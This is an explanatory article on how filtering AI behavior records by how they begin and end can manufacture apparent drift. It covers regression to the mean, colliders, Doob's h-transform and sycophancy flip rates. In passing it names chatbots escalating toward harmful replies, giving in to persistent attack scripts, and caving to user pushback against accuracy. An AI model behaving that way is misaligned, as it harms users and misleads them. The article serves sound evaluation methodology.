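# Selection on outcomes in studies of how AI model behavior changes over time

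## What it means to select trajectories by how they begin and end

Selection on outcomes means choosing what to study according to how it turned out. In research on AI models, it usually means keeping some records of a model's behavior and discarding others based on how each record ended, and often on how it began. Researchers do this when they want to know whether a model behaves worse as a conversation or task goes on, but the selection can create the trend they are looking for. If they keep only records that start well and end badly, behavior will appear to worsen over time even if the model was no more likely to behave badly late than early.

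In a hypothetical study, a team collects 1,000 conversations between people and a chatbot. Each has ten turns, where a turn is one user message and the reply to it. A second model scores every reply for harm, from 0 (harmless) to 10. The first reply scores 2 or less in 700 conversations, the last reply scores 7 or more in 100, and 40 conversations meet both conditions. The team keeps those 40, averages their scores at each turn, and plots the averages, which rise from about 1 to about 8.

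Each scored conversation is a trajectory, the ordered record of one run, with a score for each step. The steps can also be the actions of an agent (a model that does a task by issuing commands and reading the results) or the sentences of a chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before its answer. The team's rule for keeping runs is an outcome filter. The team hopes to find drift, a change in the model's expected behavior as a run proceeds, measured over all runs. Drift toward more harmful or more extreme behavior is called escalation. The plot shows only apparent drift, the trend among the runs that passed the filter, whatever its cause.

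Without a check on the scoring, a rise in scores over a conversation may partly reflect how the replies were judged rather than how the model behaved. In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), a classifier model rated each reply on a three-point scale from worsening the user's situation to improving it. The researchers gave the classifier a description of the scenario but withheld the earlier turns, because a model's conduct in turns one to eight would influence the rating of turn nine. They accepted that a reply that is harmful only in light of earlier turns may then look harmless. As a check, *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) compares scoring with and without the full conversation.

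Teams have understandable reasons to filter. One is that failures are rare. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, rated 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. The most common severe problem they measured was a severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality, which they found in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. A random sample of 100 would probably contain no such case. Logs are also long. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, had 391,562 messages from just 19 people, far too many to read and label by hand, so they had a language model score each message from 0 to 10 against a list of 28 behaviors. Researchers also tend to study cases where something has already gone wrong. They learned of those 19 people because the people had reported psychological harm from using chatbots,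 and some had already appeared in the press.

### Four claims from one plot

The team's rising line can support four quite different claims, and only one of them comes free.

The average score rose in the kept runs because of how the team selected them. Each one began at 2 or below and ended at 7 or above, so the average had to rise by at least five points, whatever the chatbot did. If the team had instead kept the conversations that began at 7 or above and ended at 2 or below, the same 1,000 logs would have made the chatbot appear to calm down.

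The claim that the model tends to rise is about the chatbot, so testing it requires all 1,000 conversations. If their average is the same at turn ten as at turn one, there is no overall drift, and falls in other conversations offset the forty climbs. To learn how steep a rise the filter would produce by itself, the team would need a null model, which describes how trajectories would look without drift.

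The claim that a rise predicts harm matters most to anyone who wants to build an alarm. Suppose the score climbed noticeably between turns two and five in 30 of the 40 kept runs. Those runs alone cannot show whether the climb predicts harm, because that also depends on how often it appears in the 660 other conversations that began low but did not end high. If 495 of those show the same early climb, then 30 of 525 climbing conversations ended in harm. That is 5.7 percent, the same rate as among all 700 that began low, so the climb does not help predict harm. If only 66 of the 660 show it, the rate is 31 percent after a climb and 1.7 percent without one, and the alarm is worth building.

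In a discussion of this problem, which is well known in political science, Geddes (1990), *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, wrote that a researcher who studies only the countries with the outcome of interest "can collect only half the information needed". Her example was research on fast-growing economies such as Taiwan, South Korea and Brazil. Scholars had noticed that governments there kept labor weak, and concluded that weak labor helps growth. When Geddes scored labor repression in a much wider set of developing countries, including slow-growing ones, it accounted for about 7 percent of the variation in growth, and more repression went with slightly slower growth. She did not take this as a disproof, since a two-variable comparison leaves out other influences, but it removed the evidence that had made the idea persuasive.

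Even a full set of conversations can't establish that the history caused the harm, because the possible causes change together. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* holds the harmful objective and the general procedure fixed and scores safety throughout, but it notes that turn depth, accumulated user messages and the model's own earlier replies all change at once. A bad reply at turn ten might result from the nine turns before it, or it might result from the tenth message alone, which would have drawn the same reply at turn one. Telling these apart requires an intervention, such as putting the same message after a different history.

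### Where the bias gets in

Regression to the mean is the tendency of a second measurement to lie closer to the average when the first was selected for being extreme. Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026), in *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, give the example of a student with a very high midterm score, who will on average do worse on the final exam without having become less able. In the team's data, the effect begins with selection at turn one. Some first replies scored low because the conversation was safe, others because of a lucky sample from the model or a lenient verdict from the judge, and that luck does not carry over to turn two. The effect also works backwards in time. The statistician Francis Galton found in the 1880s that, on average, tall parents have children shorter than themselves and tall children also have shorter parents. In the same way, selecting conversations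 for high scores at turn ten makes turn nine look like a lower point on the way up.

*Scientific Misunderstanding*, a reply to the essay by Shiffrin and his co-authors, complains that saying scores changed "because of regression" adds nothing to saying that they changed. The complaint is fair, so a team that invokes regression should say which part of the score was temporary. The team can measure that part by scoring the same reply twice or by sampling several replies to the same message.

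A confounder is a common cause of two variables. In the example, the subject of the conversation is a confounder, because a user asking about weapons will raise the scores at both turn five and turn ten. The two scores will then be correlated even if nothing said at turn five affects turn ten. This is a problem when the team interprets an early climb as the cause of a bad ending.

A collider is a variable with two or more causes, and selecting on it creates an association between causes that were independent. *Inferring Causal Relationships Between Risk Factors and Outcomes* illustrates this with an ear, nose and throat clinic. Even if ear infections and throat infections are unrelated in the population, a clinic patient without one is more likely to have the other, because patients come to the clinic with some complaint. In the team's study, the collider is the score at turn ten, and dropping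 runs because of that score introduces the bias. Suppose a high final score can come from a persistent user or from a topic on which the chatbot has weak safeguards, and the two are unrelated across all 1,000 conversations. Among the forty the team kept, conversations with mild users will tend to be on weakly guarded topics. A reader of those forty might wrongly conclude that mild users seek out such topics.

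According to *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, failing to condition on a confounder can cause bias, and so can conditioning on a collider. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (Pan and Pan, 2026) examines tests of whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. Evaluators sometimes keep only the problems the model answered correctly, and this filter can involve both a confounder and a collider. Problem difficulty can lower both the chance of a correct answer and the test score, so it is a confounder. Correctness is a collider because a correct answer can come from either the written reasoning or a shortcut.

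Survivorship is the bias from studying only runs that lasted long enough, or ended well enough, to be observed. *Selection bias* retells the standard illustration, Abraham Wald's advice to armor wartime bombers where the returning planes had no damage, because planes hit there had not come back. In the invented study, survivorship enters before anyone applies a filter, when the team decides to collect conversations of ten turns. Users whom the chatbot refuses may leave at turn three. Those still talking at turn ten would then be disproportionately users whose requests it had granted, and a difference that existed from the start can look like an effect of long conversations. *Collider scope* (Munafò, Tilling and colleagues, 2017) treats such dropout as another case of selecting on a collider, so these categories overlap.

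### What the filter looks at

A filter on the start alone keeps the 700 conversations with a harmless first reply, however they end. This is the mildest kind of filter because the endings can still vary, but it fixes the rate of harmful replies at turn one. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *EUDAIMONIA*, a benchmark of harmful social behavior such as flattery and feigned emotion, continued 270 conversations for three more exchanges with a simulated user. Where the first reply had kept to a given rule, the model broke that rule 25.6 percent of the time at turn two and 31.5 percent at turn four. Where the first reply had broken it, the rate stayed near 68 percent. Because the groups were defined by their first replies, their rates at turn one were 0 and 100 percent. One group therefore seems to get much worse by turn two and the other much better, although both contain the same models. The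 first group's slower rise from turn two to turn four is a better place to look for drift.

A filter on the end alone keeps the 100 conversations that finished at 7 or above, including 60 that did not begin low. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) shows how such a filter can mislead. It simulated ecological populations under constant conditions and found that those that happened to collapse tended to show "warning signs" beforehand. Filters on the end are easy to miss because they are often applied as data cleaning. *CodeTracer* (2026), a study of coding agents, started from 7,936 trajectories, removed 1,425 that timed out, and later removed 1,958 correct runs of fewer than ten steps as uninformative about failure. That is reasonable for a study of failures, but the remaining set contains short failures and no short successes, so anyone who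 used it to study whether longer runs fail more often would get a skewed answer.

When the length of a run depends on how well it went, requiring a minimum length also selects runs partly by how they end, though less obviously. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) reports using a minimum length, dropping 21,820 of the 345,667 agent runs collected because they had fewer than five steps that could be labeled.

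The invented team filtered on both ends, which fixes both the first and last points of the line. Huang and colleagues did something similar with WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. From 55,207 conversations of two to five turns with a clean opening, they kept 229 in which a later reply broke a rule. Most of the excluded conversations were removed by a filter that admitted only casual chat and passed under 10 percent of second messages, so the ratio is not a violation rate. They used the 229 as a test set, giving the same conversations to 16 models, and did not offer them as proof that models decay.

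They also cut each of those conversations after its last confirmed violation, which resembles the remaining kind of selection, stopping a run when the event occurs. A script that stops attacking a chatbot once it complies does this automatically. Every successful attack ends on the chatbot's worst reply, and only conversations in which the chatbot has not yet complied reach the later turns, so an average over turns mixes different sets of conversations. A more suitable quantity is the hazard, the probability that the event happens at a given turn among the runs in which it has not yet happened.

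An author can also select on the outcome within a single series by choosing where it ends. Geddes describes an essay by the economist Albert Hirschman, who argued that Chile's inflation would come under control as rival groups learned that their contest was futile. His series ended in 1961, after inflation had fallen from 33 percent in 1958 and 1959 to 5 and 10 percent in the next two years. Geddes extended the series to 1972 and found that the improvement was just two unusual years.

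### What selected runs are good for

Failures are still the right sample when the question is what failures look like. Reading a thousand conversations to find forty bad ones would then waste time. Geddes criticized selecting cases by their outcomes, but she thought studies of such cases were "ideal for digging into the details" of how things come about. These studies suggest causes and reveal anomalies that existing theories cannot explain, but in her view they cannot test the theories they suggest.

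The safest practice is to count how often an outcome occurs before selecting cases to study. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) scores 1,250 pairs of prompts and responses for severity and finds that the response was more severe than the prompt in 40 of them, or 3.2 percent. It then examines those 40 and finds two recurring patterns: the model added harmful detail that nobody had requested, or it answered an already harmful request at the same or higher severity. Thirty-two of the 40 began with a safe prompt, a share the paper presents as descriptive, with an interval from 65 to 90 percent. Readers therefore learn both how often escalation happened and what it looked like, without having to infer one from the other.

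Moore and colleagues had no such denominator, and they call their aim descriptive. They also left out logs that showed no sign of delusion. Their finding that 15.5 percent of user messages displayed delusional thinking therefore describes 19 people in trouble and can't be generalized to chatbot users at large. It is still useful, because designing a safeguard for such conversations requires knowing what happens in them.

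Selected runs are enough to settle some questions. One well-documented case shows that a failure is possible. A set of failures can also show that a condition is not necessary. If five of the team's forty conversations reached a high score without role-play, then role-play is not required for that outcome, whatever happened in the other 960.

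## How much drift the filter produces by itself

The team's filter guarantees a rise of at least five points, but that minimum doesn't determine how the rise is spread over the turns in between, or whether real drift would make it steeper. Both questions have exact answers in simple models of a run, and part of the answer holds for every process, including a chatbot that nobody knows how to model.

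### A rise that no process can avoid

After step t, a run has a chance pₜ of reaching the selected ending, given everything that has happened in it so far. In the team's study, p₀, the chance given only a low start, is 40 in 700, or 5.7 percent. Each reply moves the chance up or down. By the end, it is 1 for a run that passes the filter and 0 for a run that fails.

Averaged over all runs, this chance stays constant. Suppose it is 5 percent now, and the next reply will either raise it to 8 percent or lower it to 2 percent, with equal probability. Those two values must average 5 percent, because the present chance is the average of its possible next values. This makes the chance a martingale, a sequence whose expected next value always equals its present value.

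Among the runs that pass, the average chance of passing rises. For example, 200 runs might each start with a 5 percent chance. If 100 of them move to 8 percent and the other 100 move to 2 percent, eight runs from the first group pass and two from the second. The average chance among those ten runs is 6.8 percent, so the filter has produced a rise of 1.8 percentage points without any change in the process.

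The general proof follows the same steps. Let q be a value that pₜ₊₁ may take, and P(q) its probability given the history. A run that arrives at q passes with probability q. By Bayes' rule, the share of passing runs that arrive at q is P(q) × q/pₜ, so high values count for more than they do among all runs. The average of q over passing runs is the sum of q × P(q) × q/pₜ, which is the mean of q² divided by pₜ. A mean square equals the squared mean plus the variance, and the mean of q is pₜ. Among passing runs, the expected next value is therefore

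pₜ + Var(pₜ₊₁)/pₜ

where the variance is over all runs with the same history. In the example the variance is 9 and pₜ is 5, both in percentage points, which gives the extra 1.8.

A variance is never negative, so the average chance cannot fall among the kept runs. It stays level at a step only when that step provides no information about the ending. Every kept run finishes at 1, so the average rises by exactly 1 − p₀ in total, which is larger for rarer endings and equals 94 percentage points in the team's study.

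Hart and Rinott (2020) proved the result in terms of belief in *Posterior Probabilities*. If one person does not know whether a statement is true and updates on evidence, a second person who knows it is true should expect the first person's confidence to rise. Here, the statement is that the run will pass the filter. None of the colleagues Hart and Rinott asked had known even the simpler claim about averages, although it had already appeared in the economics literature.

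The proof assumes nothing about the process, so it is relevant to safety monitors. Suppose a team builds a monitor that correctly estimates the chance of a harmful ending, and plots its readings over the conversations that ended in harm. The line will climb whether or not the model drifts. The climb does show that the monitor detects something about the ending in advance, since otherwise the line would stay flat until the last turn and then jump.

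The guarantee fails if the filter is narrower than the event whose chance is plotted. Hart and Rinott give an example with three equally likely states, two of which count as good. If the states are the possible endings of a run and the two good states are harmful endings, the chance of harm starts at 66.7 percent. After one informative signal, it averages 68.5 percent among all runs that end in harm, but 65.7 percent among runs with one particular harmful ending, because that ending tends to follow less alarming signals. A team that tracked the risk of any harm but kept only runs with that ending could therefore see the risk fall.

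The other limit matters more for plots like the team's, which show scores. A score can drop on the way to a bad ending. If the most persistent users tend to draw a firm refusal at turn nine and a harmful reply at turn ten, scores in the kept conversations will dip at turn nine. Extending the result to scores requires assuming that a higher score at a given turn goes with a higher chance of passing the filter. The kept conversations then have a higher average score at that turn than all conversations do.

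### Ten steps of a fair coin

A coin-tossing model shows how large the artifact can be. A run starts at 0 and takes ten steps, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, so its true drift is zero. The filter keeps only runs that end at 6 or more.

Of the 1,024 equally likely paths, 45 end at 6 (eight steps up and two down), ten end at 8, and one ends at 10. So 56 paths pass the filter, or 5.5 percent, close to the team's 5.7 percent. Their average end is (45 × 6 + 10 × 8 + 1 × 10)/56, or 6.43, which gives an apparent drift of 0.64 per step over ten steps.

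The average score of kept runs rises in a straight line. Reordering the steps of a passing path gives another passing path, so each step is an up-step in the same share of kept runs, 82 percent. The chance of passing, given the steps so far, rises less evenly, averaging 5.5 percent among kept runs at the start, 7.7 percent after one step, 25 percent after five and 68 percent after nine. A monitor that reported this chance would seem to detect an acceleration, even though the average score rises at a constant rate.

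Now suppose the coin is biased, so that the score really does drift.

| Probability of an up-step | True drift per step | Runs that pass | Apparent drift in kept runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.2 | 1.2% | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 5.5% | 0.64 |
| 0.6 | +0.2 | 16.7% | 0.66 |

The kept trajectories have almost the same slope whether the model is getting safer, not changing or getting worse. But the pass rate rises nearly fourteenfold from the top row to the bottom. A team that published the kept trajectories without the pass rate would omit most of its evidence about drift.

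Counting how many runs pass the filter distinguishes a fair coin from a biased one with far fewer runs than comparing where the kept runs end. Among 100 runs, the fair coin should yield five or six passes, give or take about two, and the coin with an up-probability of 0.6 should yield about 17, so 100 runs are usually enough to tell them apart. The kept runs end at an average of 6.43 for the fair coin and 6.63 for the biased one. That gap reaches two standard errors with about 80 kept runs, and a fair coin takes about 1,500 runs to produce that many.

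For longer walks, keeping only the runs that end highest raises the average endpoint above the average for all runs by about λ × σ × √T, where T is the number of steps, σ is the standard deviation of one step, and λ is the average of the corresponding top slice of a standard normal distribution. The value of λ is about 1.8 for the top 10 percent, 2.7 for the top 1 percent and 3.4 for the top 0.1 percent. The formula gives 6.4 for the ten-step walk and about 20, or 0.2 per step, for a 100-step walk with the same pass rate.

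Making the filter a hundred times stricter, from keeping one run in ten to keeping one in a thousand, does not quite double the slope. The length of the run matters more, because real drift grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the filter's contribution grows only with the square root. In ten-turn conversations, the filter's contribution can far exceed a real drift that would dominate over thousands of steps. This scaling applies only when steps accumulate, as in a random walk. If each score is an independent draw, extra turns don't change the filter's total contribution.

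### Why the kept paths hide a constant drift

The three slopes in the table differ slightly only because the filter accepts a range of end values. If it kept only the runs ending at exactly 6, the slopes would be identical.

Let u be the probability of an up-step. Any particular path with eight ups and two downs has probability u⁸(1 − u)², whatever the order of the steps. The 45 such paths are therefore equally likely, and each has probability 1/45 given the endpoint, regardless of u. This means that these paths alone can't be used to estimate u, however many are observed. The same holds if some conversations drift up and others drift down, each at its own constant rate, because the 45 paths are still equally likely within each group.

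Continuous processes behave the same way. Brownian motion is the limit of a random walk as the steps become very small and very frequent. Larmier, Mazzolo and Zoia (2019), in *Strongly constrained stochastic processes*, took Brownian motion with a constant drift and conditioned it to have a chosen distribution of end values at a fixed time. If the chosen distribution does not depend on the drift, the kept paths obey the same equation whether the original drift was upward, downward or zero.

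Some kinds of drift that vary with the score are also invisible. In *Conditioning the tanh-drift process and related diffusions on first-passage times*, François-Élie and Mazzolo (2026) studied a process that is pushed upward when it is high and downward when it is low. In conversations, this would mean that good ones get better and bad ones get worse. They build on Benjamini and Lee's result that this process and ordinary Brownian motion have the same distribution of paths once both ends are fixed.

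Adding a drift to Brownian motion multiplies the probability of each path by some factor. For a constant drift, and also for this runaway drift, the factor depends only on where the path starts, where it ends and how long it takes. Paths that agree on all three get the same factor, so their relative probabilities don't change. For a pull toward a resting level, the factor also depends on where the path went in between, so the kept runs still show the pull's effect.

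Kept runs preserve the size of the random fluctuations. Larmier and colleagues note that conditioning changes the drift of a continuous process but not the variance of its noise. This matters because larger steps can also raise the pass rate. A fair walk with steps of 2 ends at 6 or more in 17.2 percent of runs, close to the 16.7 percent for the drifting walk with steps of 1. The team can work out the step size from the kept runs, then use it with the pass rate to work out the drift. If the team still has the discarded runs, it can instead average the change over all runs.

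### How persistence shapes the line

A random walk produces a straight ramp because each step permanently changes the score. Changes in real scores may be less persistent. For example, a chatbot that gives one poor answer may return to its usual behavior on the next turn.

At the other extreme, every score is an independent draw, so selecting on the first and last turns has no effect on the turns between them. The average score of the kept conversations starts low, jumps to the ordinary average at turn two, stays there, and jumps again at the last turn.

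Most scores probably lie between these extremes, and a standard model for them is the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process. It takes random steps like Brownian motion, but a pull toward a resting level grows with the distance from that level. A process with both of its ends fixed is known as a bridge, and for both models the average path of the bridge has a formula. Let the run last for a time T, starting at a and ending at b. For Brownian motion, the average at time t is

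a + (b − a) × t/T

which is the straight line between the ends. The variance around it is σ²t(T − t)/T, zero at both ends and largest in the middle. For the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, with a and b measured from the resting level, *Sample path deviations of the Wiener and the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process from its bridges* (2010) gives the average as

a × sinh(k(T − t))/sinh(kT) + b × sinh(kt)/sinh(kT)

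Here k is the strength of the pull, and sinh is the hyperbolic sine, which is close to a straight line for small values and grows exponentially for large ones. The first term is the influence of the start, which fades over time as the second term, the influence of the end, grows. When k is close to zero, the formula reduces to the straight line.

The table below applies these formulas to ten-turn conversations whose scores start at 1 and end at 8. In the first three rows, the average over all conversations is 3 at every turn, so there is no drift. The correlation is between the scores of neighboring turns, and it equals e⁻ᵏ if one turn is one unit of time.

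| Persistence | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent scores | 1.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 8.0 |
| Correlation 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 4.2 | 5.5 | 8.0 |
| Correlation 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 4.7 | 5.5 | 6.3 | 7.1 | 8.0 |
| Random walk | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 4.9 | 5.7 | 6.4 | 7.2 | 8.0 |

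With a correlation of 0.5, the line settles early, stays level through the middle and starts to climb around turn eight. The filter produces this entire curve, though a researcher might look for its cause in something that happened at turn eight. Counting back from the last turn, the excess over the resting level is 5, then 2.5, then about 1.2. It halves with each step back because the correlation between one turn's score and the next is 0.5. *Rare events of small-noise Doob conditioned processes* (Mamede and Coghi, 2026) describes the same contrast in its examples: the typical Brownian path between fixed ends is linear in time, while the mean-reverting path quickly approaches its resting level and stays near it until late in the interval.

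Persistence also determines how much can be learned from the kept runs. If scores are independent and the average over all runs really rises from 2.5 to 3.5, the middle turns of the kept runs will show that rise accurately, and the team need only ignore the first and last turns. If scores follow a random walk, the filter distorts every turn. With a correlation of 0.5, the filter still moves the average from 2.8 to 3.2 between turns four and six, so a small real drift there would be hard to separate from the filter's effect. This effect on the middle turns shrinks in longer runs. The variance formula in *Boundary crossing problems and functional transformations for Ornstein-Uhlenbeck processes* (2022) implies that, far from both ends, the kept runs also have the same spread as unfiltered ones.

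A single number for persistence can mislead, however. Neighboring scores may be correlated because each conversation has its own constant level, perhaps set by its topic, with independent noise on top. The kept runs then have a flat middle even if the correlation is high, because the first and last scores give the same information about that level at every turn in between. The team can tell this case from mean reversion by comparing scores that are further apart, since the correlation fades as the gap grows only under mean reversion.

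### Doob's rule for the added drift

The mathematician Joseph Doob found the general rule behind these examples. He began with Brownian motion on an interval and kept only the paths that left it at the upper end, according to Chetrite and Touchette's *Nonequilibrium Markov processes conditioned on large deviations* (2014). The resulting rule, Doob's h-transform, applies to any Markov process, a process whose future depends on its past only through its present state.

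Let h(x) be the probability that a run in state x will reach the selected ending and so be kept. Among kept runs, the probability of moving from x to y is the original probability, P(x, y), multiplied by h(y)/h(x). This is because a fraction P(x, y) of the runs at x move to y, and a fraction h(y) of those are kept. Dividing the product by h(x), the fraction of all runs at x that are kept, gives the share of kept runs at x that move to y. The filter therefore changes the probability of each step by the same factor as the step changes the chance of being kept.

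Doob's problem has an easy version for a fair walk. Suppose a conversation ends when its score falls to 0, because the user gives up, or when it reaches N, because the chatbot has done serious harm. The team keeps the conversations that reach N. For a fair walk, the chance of passing from any score is the average of the chances from the two neighboring scores. It is 0 at the bottom and 1 at the top, so it must be the straight line h(x) = x/N. The probability of an up-step in the kept runs is then

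½ × ((x + 1)/N)/(x/N) = (x + 1)/(2x)

Camargo and Popov (2016), in *One-dimensional random interlacements*, derive this step by step. At a score of 1, the next step is always up, since a step down would have ended the run. The probability of a step up is 75 percent at 2, 60 percent at 5, and 55 percent at 10. At a score of x, the average step is 1/x. Bloemendal (2010), in *Doob's h-transform*, points out that this result doesn't depend on N, the threshold for harm, so the kept runs move in the same way whether the threshold is 20 or 2,000. A plot of these runs would suggest that the chatbot moves quickly away from safe behavior and then slows down, even though it has no tendency to move in either direction.

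The effect does not depend on steps of equal size. *Fluctuations of Discrete-Time Random Walks* (2026) treats walks with more general steps, replacing x with a suitable function of the score. For these walks, keeping only runs that have stayed above zero for a very long time leads, in the limit, to the same process as keeping only runs that reach a very high level before dropping to zero.

For a continuous process, the drift that the filter adds is σ² times the slope of the logarithm of h. For Brownian motion that must end at b at time T, this comes to

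(b − x)/(T − t)

or the remaining distance divided by the remaining time. A run that has fallen behind is pushed harder, and the push grows as the deadline approaches. The ten-step walk behaves in a similar way. After five steps, a kept run that has gone up every time goes up again with probability 69 percent, while one with only three ups so far must go up on all five remaining steps. Kept runs therefore look as if something were steering them toward a target and correcting their course. A researcher who looks for signs of goal-directed behavior in trajectories selected by their endings should expect to find this pattern in coin tosses.

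Mamede and Coghi state that discarding the runs that miss the target gives exactly the same paths, with the same probabilities, as adding Doob's drift to the process and discarding nothing. So no test on the kept paths alone can show whether the filter or the model supplied the drift. They also note that, of all processes certain to reach the target, the one with Doob's drift differs least from the original in relative entropy, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.

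A test can rule out simpler explanations. For example, an unfiltered walk that went up 82 percent of the time would have the same average line as the kept ten-step runs, but about a quarter of its runs would end below 6, whereas none of the kept runs do.

### When the filter reverses the sign

The rule also shows that a filter can turn a downward drift into an upward one of the same size. Suppose a chatbot tends to become safer, so that its score goes up with probability 0.4 and down with probability 0.6. The team lets each conversation run as long as necessary and keeps those whose score ever reaches six points above its starting value.

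The chance that such a walk ever gains one point is 0.4/0.6, or two-thirds, so the chance that it ever gains six is two-thirds to the sixth power, or 8.8 percent. Each step up brings the threshold one point closer, which multiplies the chance of passing by 1.5. By Doob's rule, the kept runs therefore go up with probability 0.4 × 1.5, or 0.6. Until they reach the threshold, they are indistinguishable from runs of a second chatbot that tends to become more harmful as fast as the first tends to become less harmful, and that would reach the threshold every time. *Excursions of excited random walks on integers* (2013) gives the mirror image of this example, in which a walk that tends to the right tends to the left once it is required to reach zero.

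Time to failure does not distinguish the two chatbots either. Larmier and colleagues took their question from the physicists Krapivsky and Redner, who found that, among paths that reach a given level, the time taken has the same distribution whether the paths drift toward the level or away from it. A team that reported only how quickly its successful attacks worked would get the same figures for a chatbot that was slowly weakening as for one that was slowly recovering.

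### What the argument assumes

These results depend on different assumptions about the process. The chance of passing is guaranteed to rise for any process. Kept runs hide the drift only if the drift is constant or belongs to the special family that includes the runaway process. A drift that changes partway through a run shows in the kept runs.

For example, the ten-step walk might be fair for five steps and then go up with probability 0.7 at each step. The true drift is 0 per step in the first half and 0.4 in the second. Among runs that end at 6 or more, the average rises 0.53 per step in the first half and 0.78 in the second. The filter raises both slopes, by different amounts, but the line still gets steeper in the second half. This bend would be evidence of change only if the team knew that its scores behaved like a walk, because mean reversion also bends the line upward near the end.

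The filters above select on where a run ends or whether it reaches a level. A team might instead keep conversations with a high average score over all their turns. If scores are independent, this filter raises the mean score of the kept conversations by the same amount at every turn and produces no trend. If scores follow a random walk from a fixed starting point, the mean climbs steeply at first and then levels off, because an early rise lifts more of the turns being averaged than a late one. Chetrite and Touchette show that filters on averages over time need a generalized version of Doob's transform, and that for long runs the resulting process matches the typical behavior of the kept runs.

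A score from 0 to 10 cannot follow a true random walk, because it cannot go past its limits. Near a floor or a ceiling, the straight lines and hyperbolic sines are only approximations. *Conditioned diffusion processes with an absorbing boundary condition* (Monthus and Mazzolo, 2022) gives the more general formula for a bridge. The probability of being at x at time t, given both ends, is the probability of getting from the start to x, times the probability of getting from x to the end, divided by the probability of getting from the start to the end. The formula applies to any Markov process with known transition probabilities, including one with limits, and a team can estimate those probabilities from unfiltered runs.

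For a chatbot, the hardest assumption to defend is that the score is the state. Two conversations may both score 3 at turn five, one because the user asked about a recipe and the other because the chatbot partly refused a request for a weapon, but their chances of ending at 8 are very different. Doob's rule still holds if the state is the entire transcript, since a language model's next reply depends on the text before it. Among kept conversations, each possible reply then becomes more or less likely according to how it changes the chance of a harmful ending, taking into account what the user may do next. There is no simple formula for h in this case, but the team could estimate it at a given point by restarting the conversation from there many times with a simulated user and counting how often it ends in harm.

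## Regression to the mean when the starting state is selected

The team's filter required a low first score as well as a high last one. Selecting for low first scores would produce a rise even if the team ignored the last scores, and two scores per conversation are enough to work out the size of that rise.

### Galton's fraction

Galton also measured the effect, estimating that children keep about two-thirds of their parents' deviation from average height. If both parents are three inches taller than average for their sex, their children will on average be about two inches taller than average.

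The general rule concerns two measurements, X₁ and X₂, that have the same mean μ, the same spread and a correlation of ρ. For normally distributed scores, the average second measurement among cases whose first measurement was x is

E[X₂ | X₁ = x] = μ + ρ(x − μ)

A fraction ρ of the original deviation remains, and the rest disappears.

Suppose the team standardizes its harm scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 at turns one and two, and the correlation between the turns is 0.5. It keeps the tenth of conversations with the lowest first scores. Their first scores average −1.75, so their second scores should average −0.88. The chatbot appears to become more harmful by 0.88 standard deviations in one turn, and scores rise in about 84 percent of the kept conversations, although the average over all conversations hasn't changed. In the tenth with the highest first scores, the average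 falls by the same amount.

The average score at turn three depends on why the scores are correlated. If each conversation has its own constant level, the third scores also average −0.88. The team can then discard the score it used for selection, treat turn two as the starting point, and see no trend. If scores instead drift back toward a common resting level, the correlation between turns one and three is only 0.25, the third scores average −0.44, and the false rise continues. In the EUDAIMONIA benchmark, violations became somewhat more common between turns two and four in conversations with a clean first reply. A slow drift back to a common level could explain that rise, but it should also have lowered the violation rate in conversations that began with a violation, and that rate hardly changed.

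People have long mistaken regression to the mean for a discovery. In a 1933 book, the statistician Horace Secrist published data showing that the profits of strong and weak businesses drifted toward the average over the years. But the spread of profits across all businesses had hardly changed, so the businesses were not converging. In medicine, *Regression toward the mean* warns that readers are likely to mistake such changes for real drift, for example when a rehabilitation program has no control group. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* recommends checking for the effect by looking at periods when nobody intervened or by using a control group. The equivalent for a chatbot is to ask the question again without doing anything to change the answer.

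### Flipped answers without any pressure

This problem is common in research on sycophancy, a model's tendency to give in to a user at the expense of accuracy. In a typical test, researchers ask a question, push back on the model's answer and ask again. They report a flip rate, the share of answers that changed, and often select on the starting state by counting only the answers that were right at first.

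In a hypothetical test of 1,000 questions, a model answers half of them correctly 95 percent of the time and the other half 65 percent of the time. On the first pass, it gets about 475 of the easier questions and 325 of the harder ones right, or 800 in all. The researchers then ask every question again in a new session, with no pushback. Of the 800 right answers, about 138 (17 percent) become wrong, 24 on easier questions and 114 on harder ones. Of the 200 wrong answers, about 138 (69 percent) become right, so accuracy remains 80 percent.

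A researcher might conclude from the first figure alone that the model abandons one correct answer in six when asked again, or from the second alone that asking again is an excellent way to fix mistakes.

The 17 percent follows from a short formula. If the chance of a right answer to some question is p, the chance of two right answers in a row is p². Over all questions this averages m² + v, where m is the mean accuracy and v is the variance of p between questions. The share of initially right answers that turn wrong is therefore

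1 − m − v/m

Here m is 0.8 and v is 0.0225, which gives 0.172. The rate is highest, at 1 − m, when all questions are equally hard. It falls to zero when every question is one the model always gets right or always gets wrong. Two models with the same accuracy can therefore have very different flip rates before anyone applies pressure.

Counting answer changes in both directions prevents the worst misreadings. *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026) states that, over the same items, the change in accuracy equals the share of all items whose answers went from wrong to right minus the share whose answers went from right to wrong. A rate among initially correct answers measures something else, and the paper calls for labeling it as such. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) recommends that benchmarks report how often models correct themselves alongside how often they cave, and check the break-even point before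 calling pushback harmful. At 80 percent accuracy there are four right answers for every wrong one, so accuracy holds steady if the correction rate is four times the caving rate.

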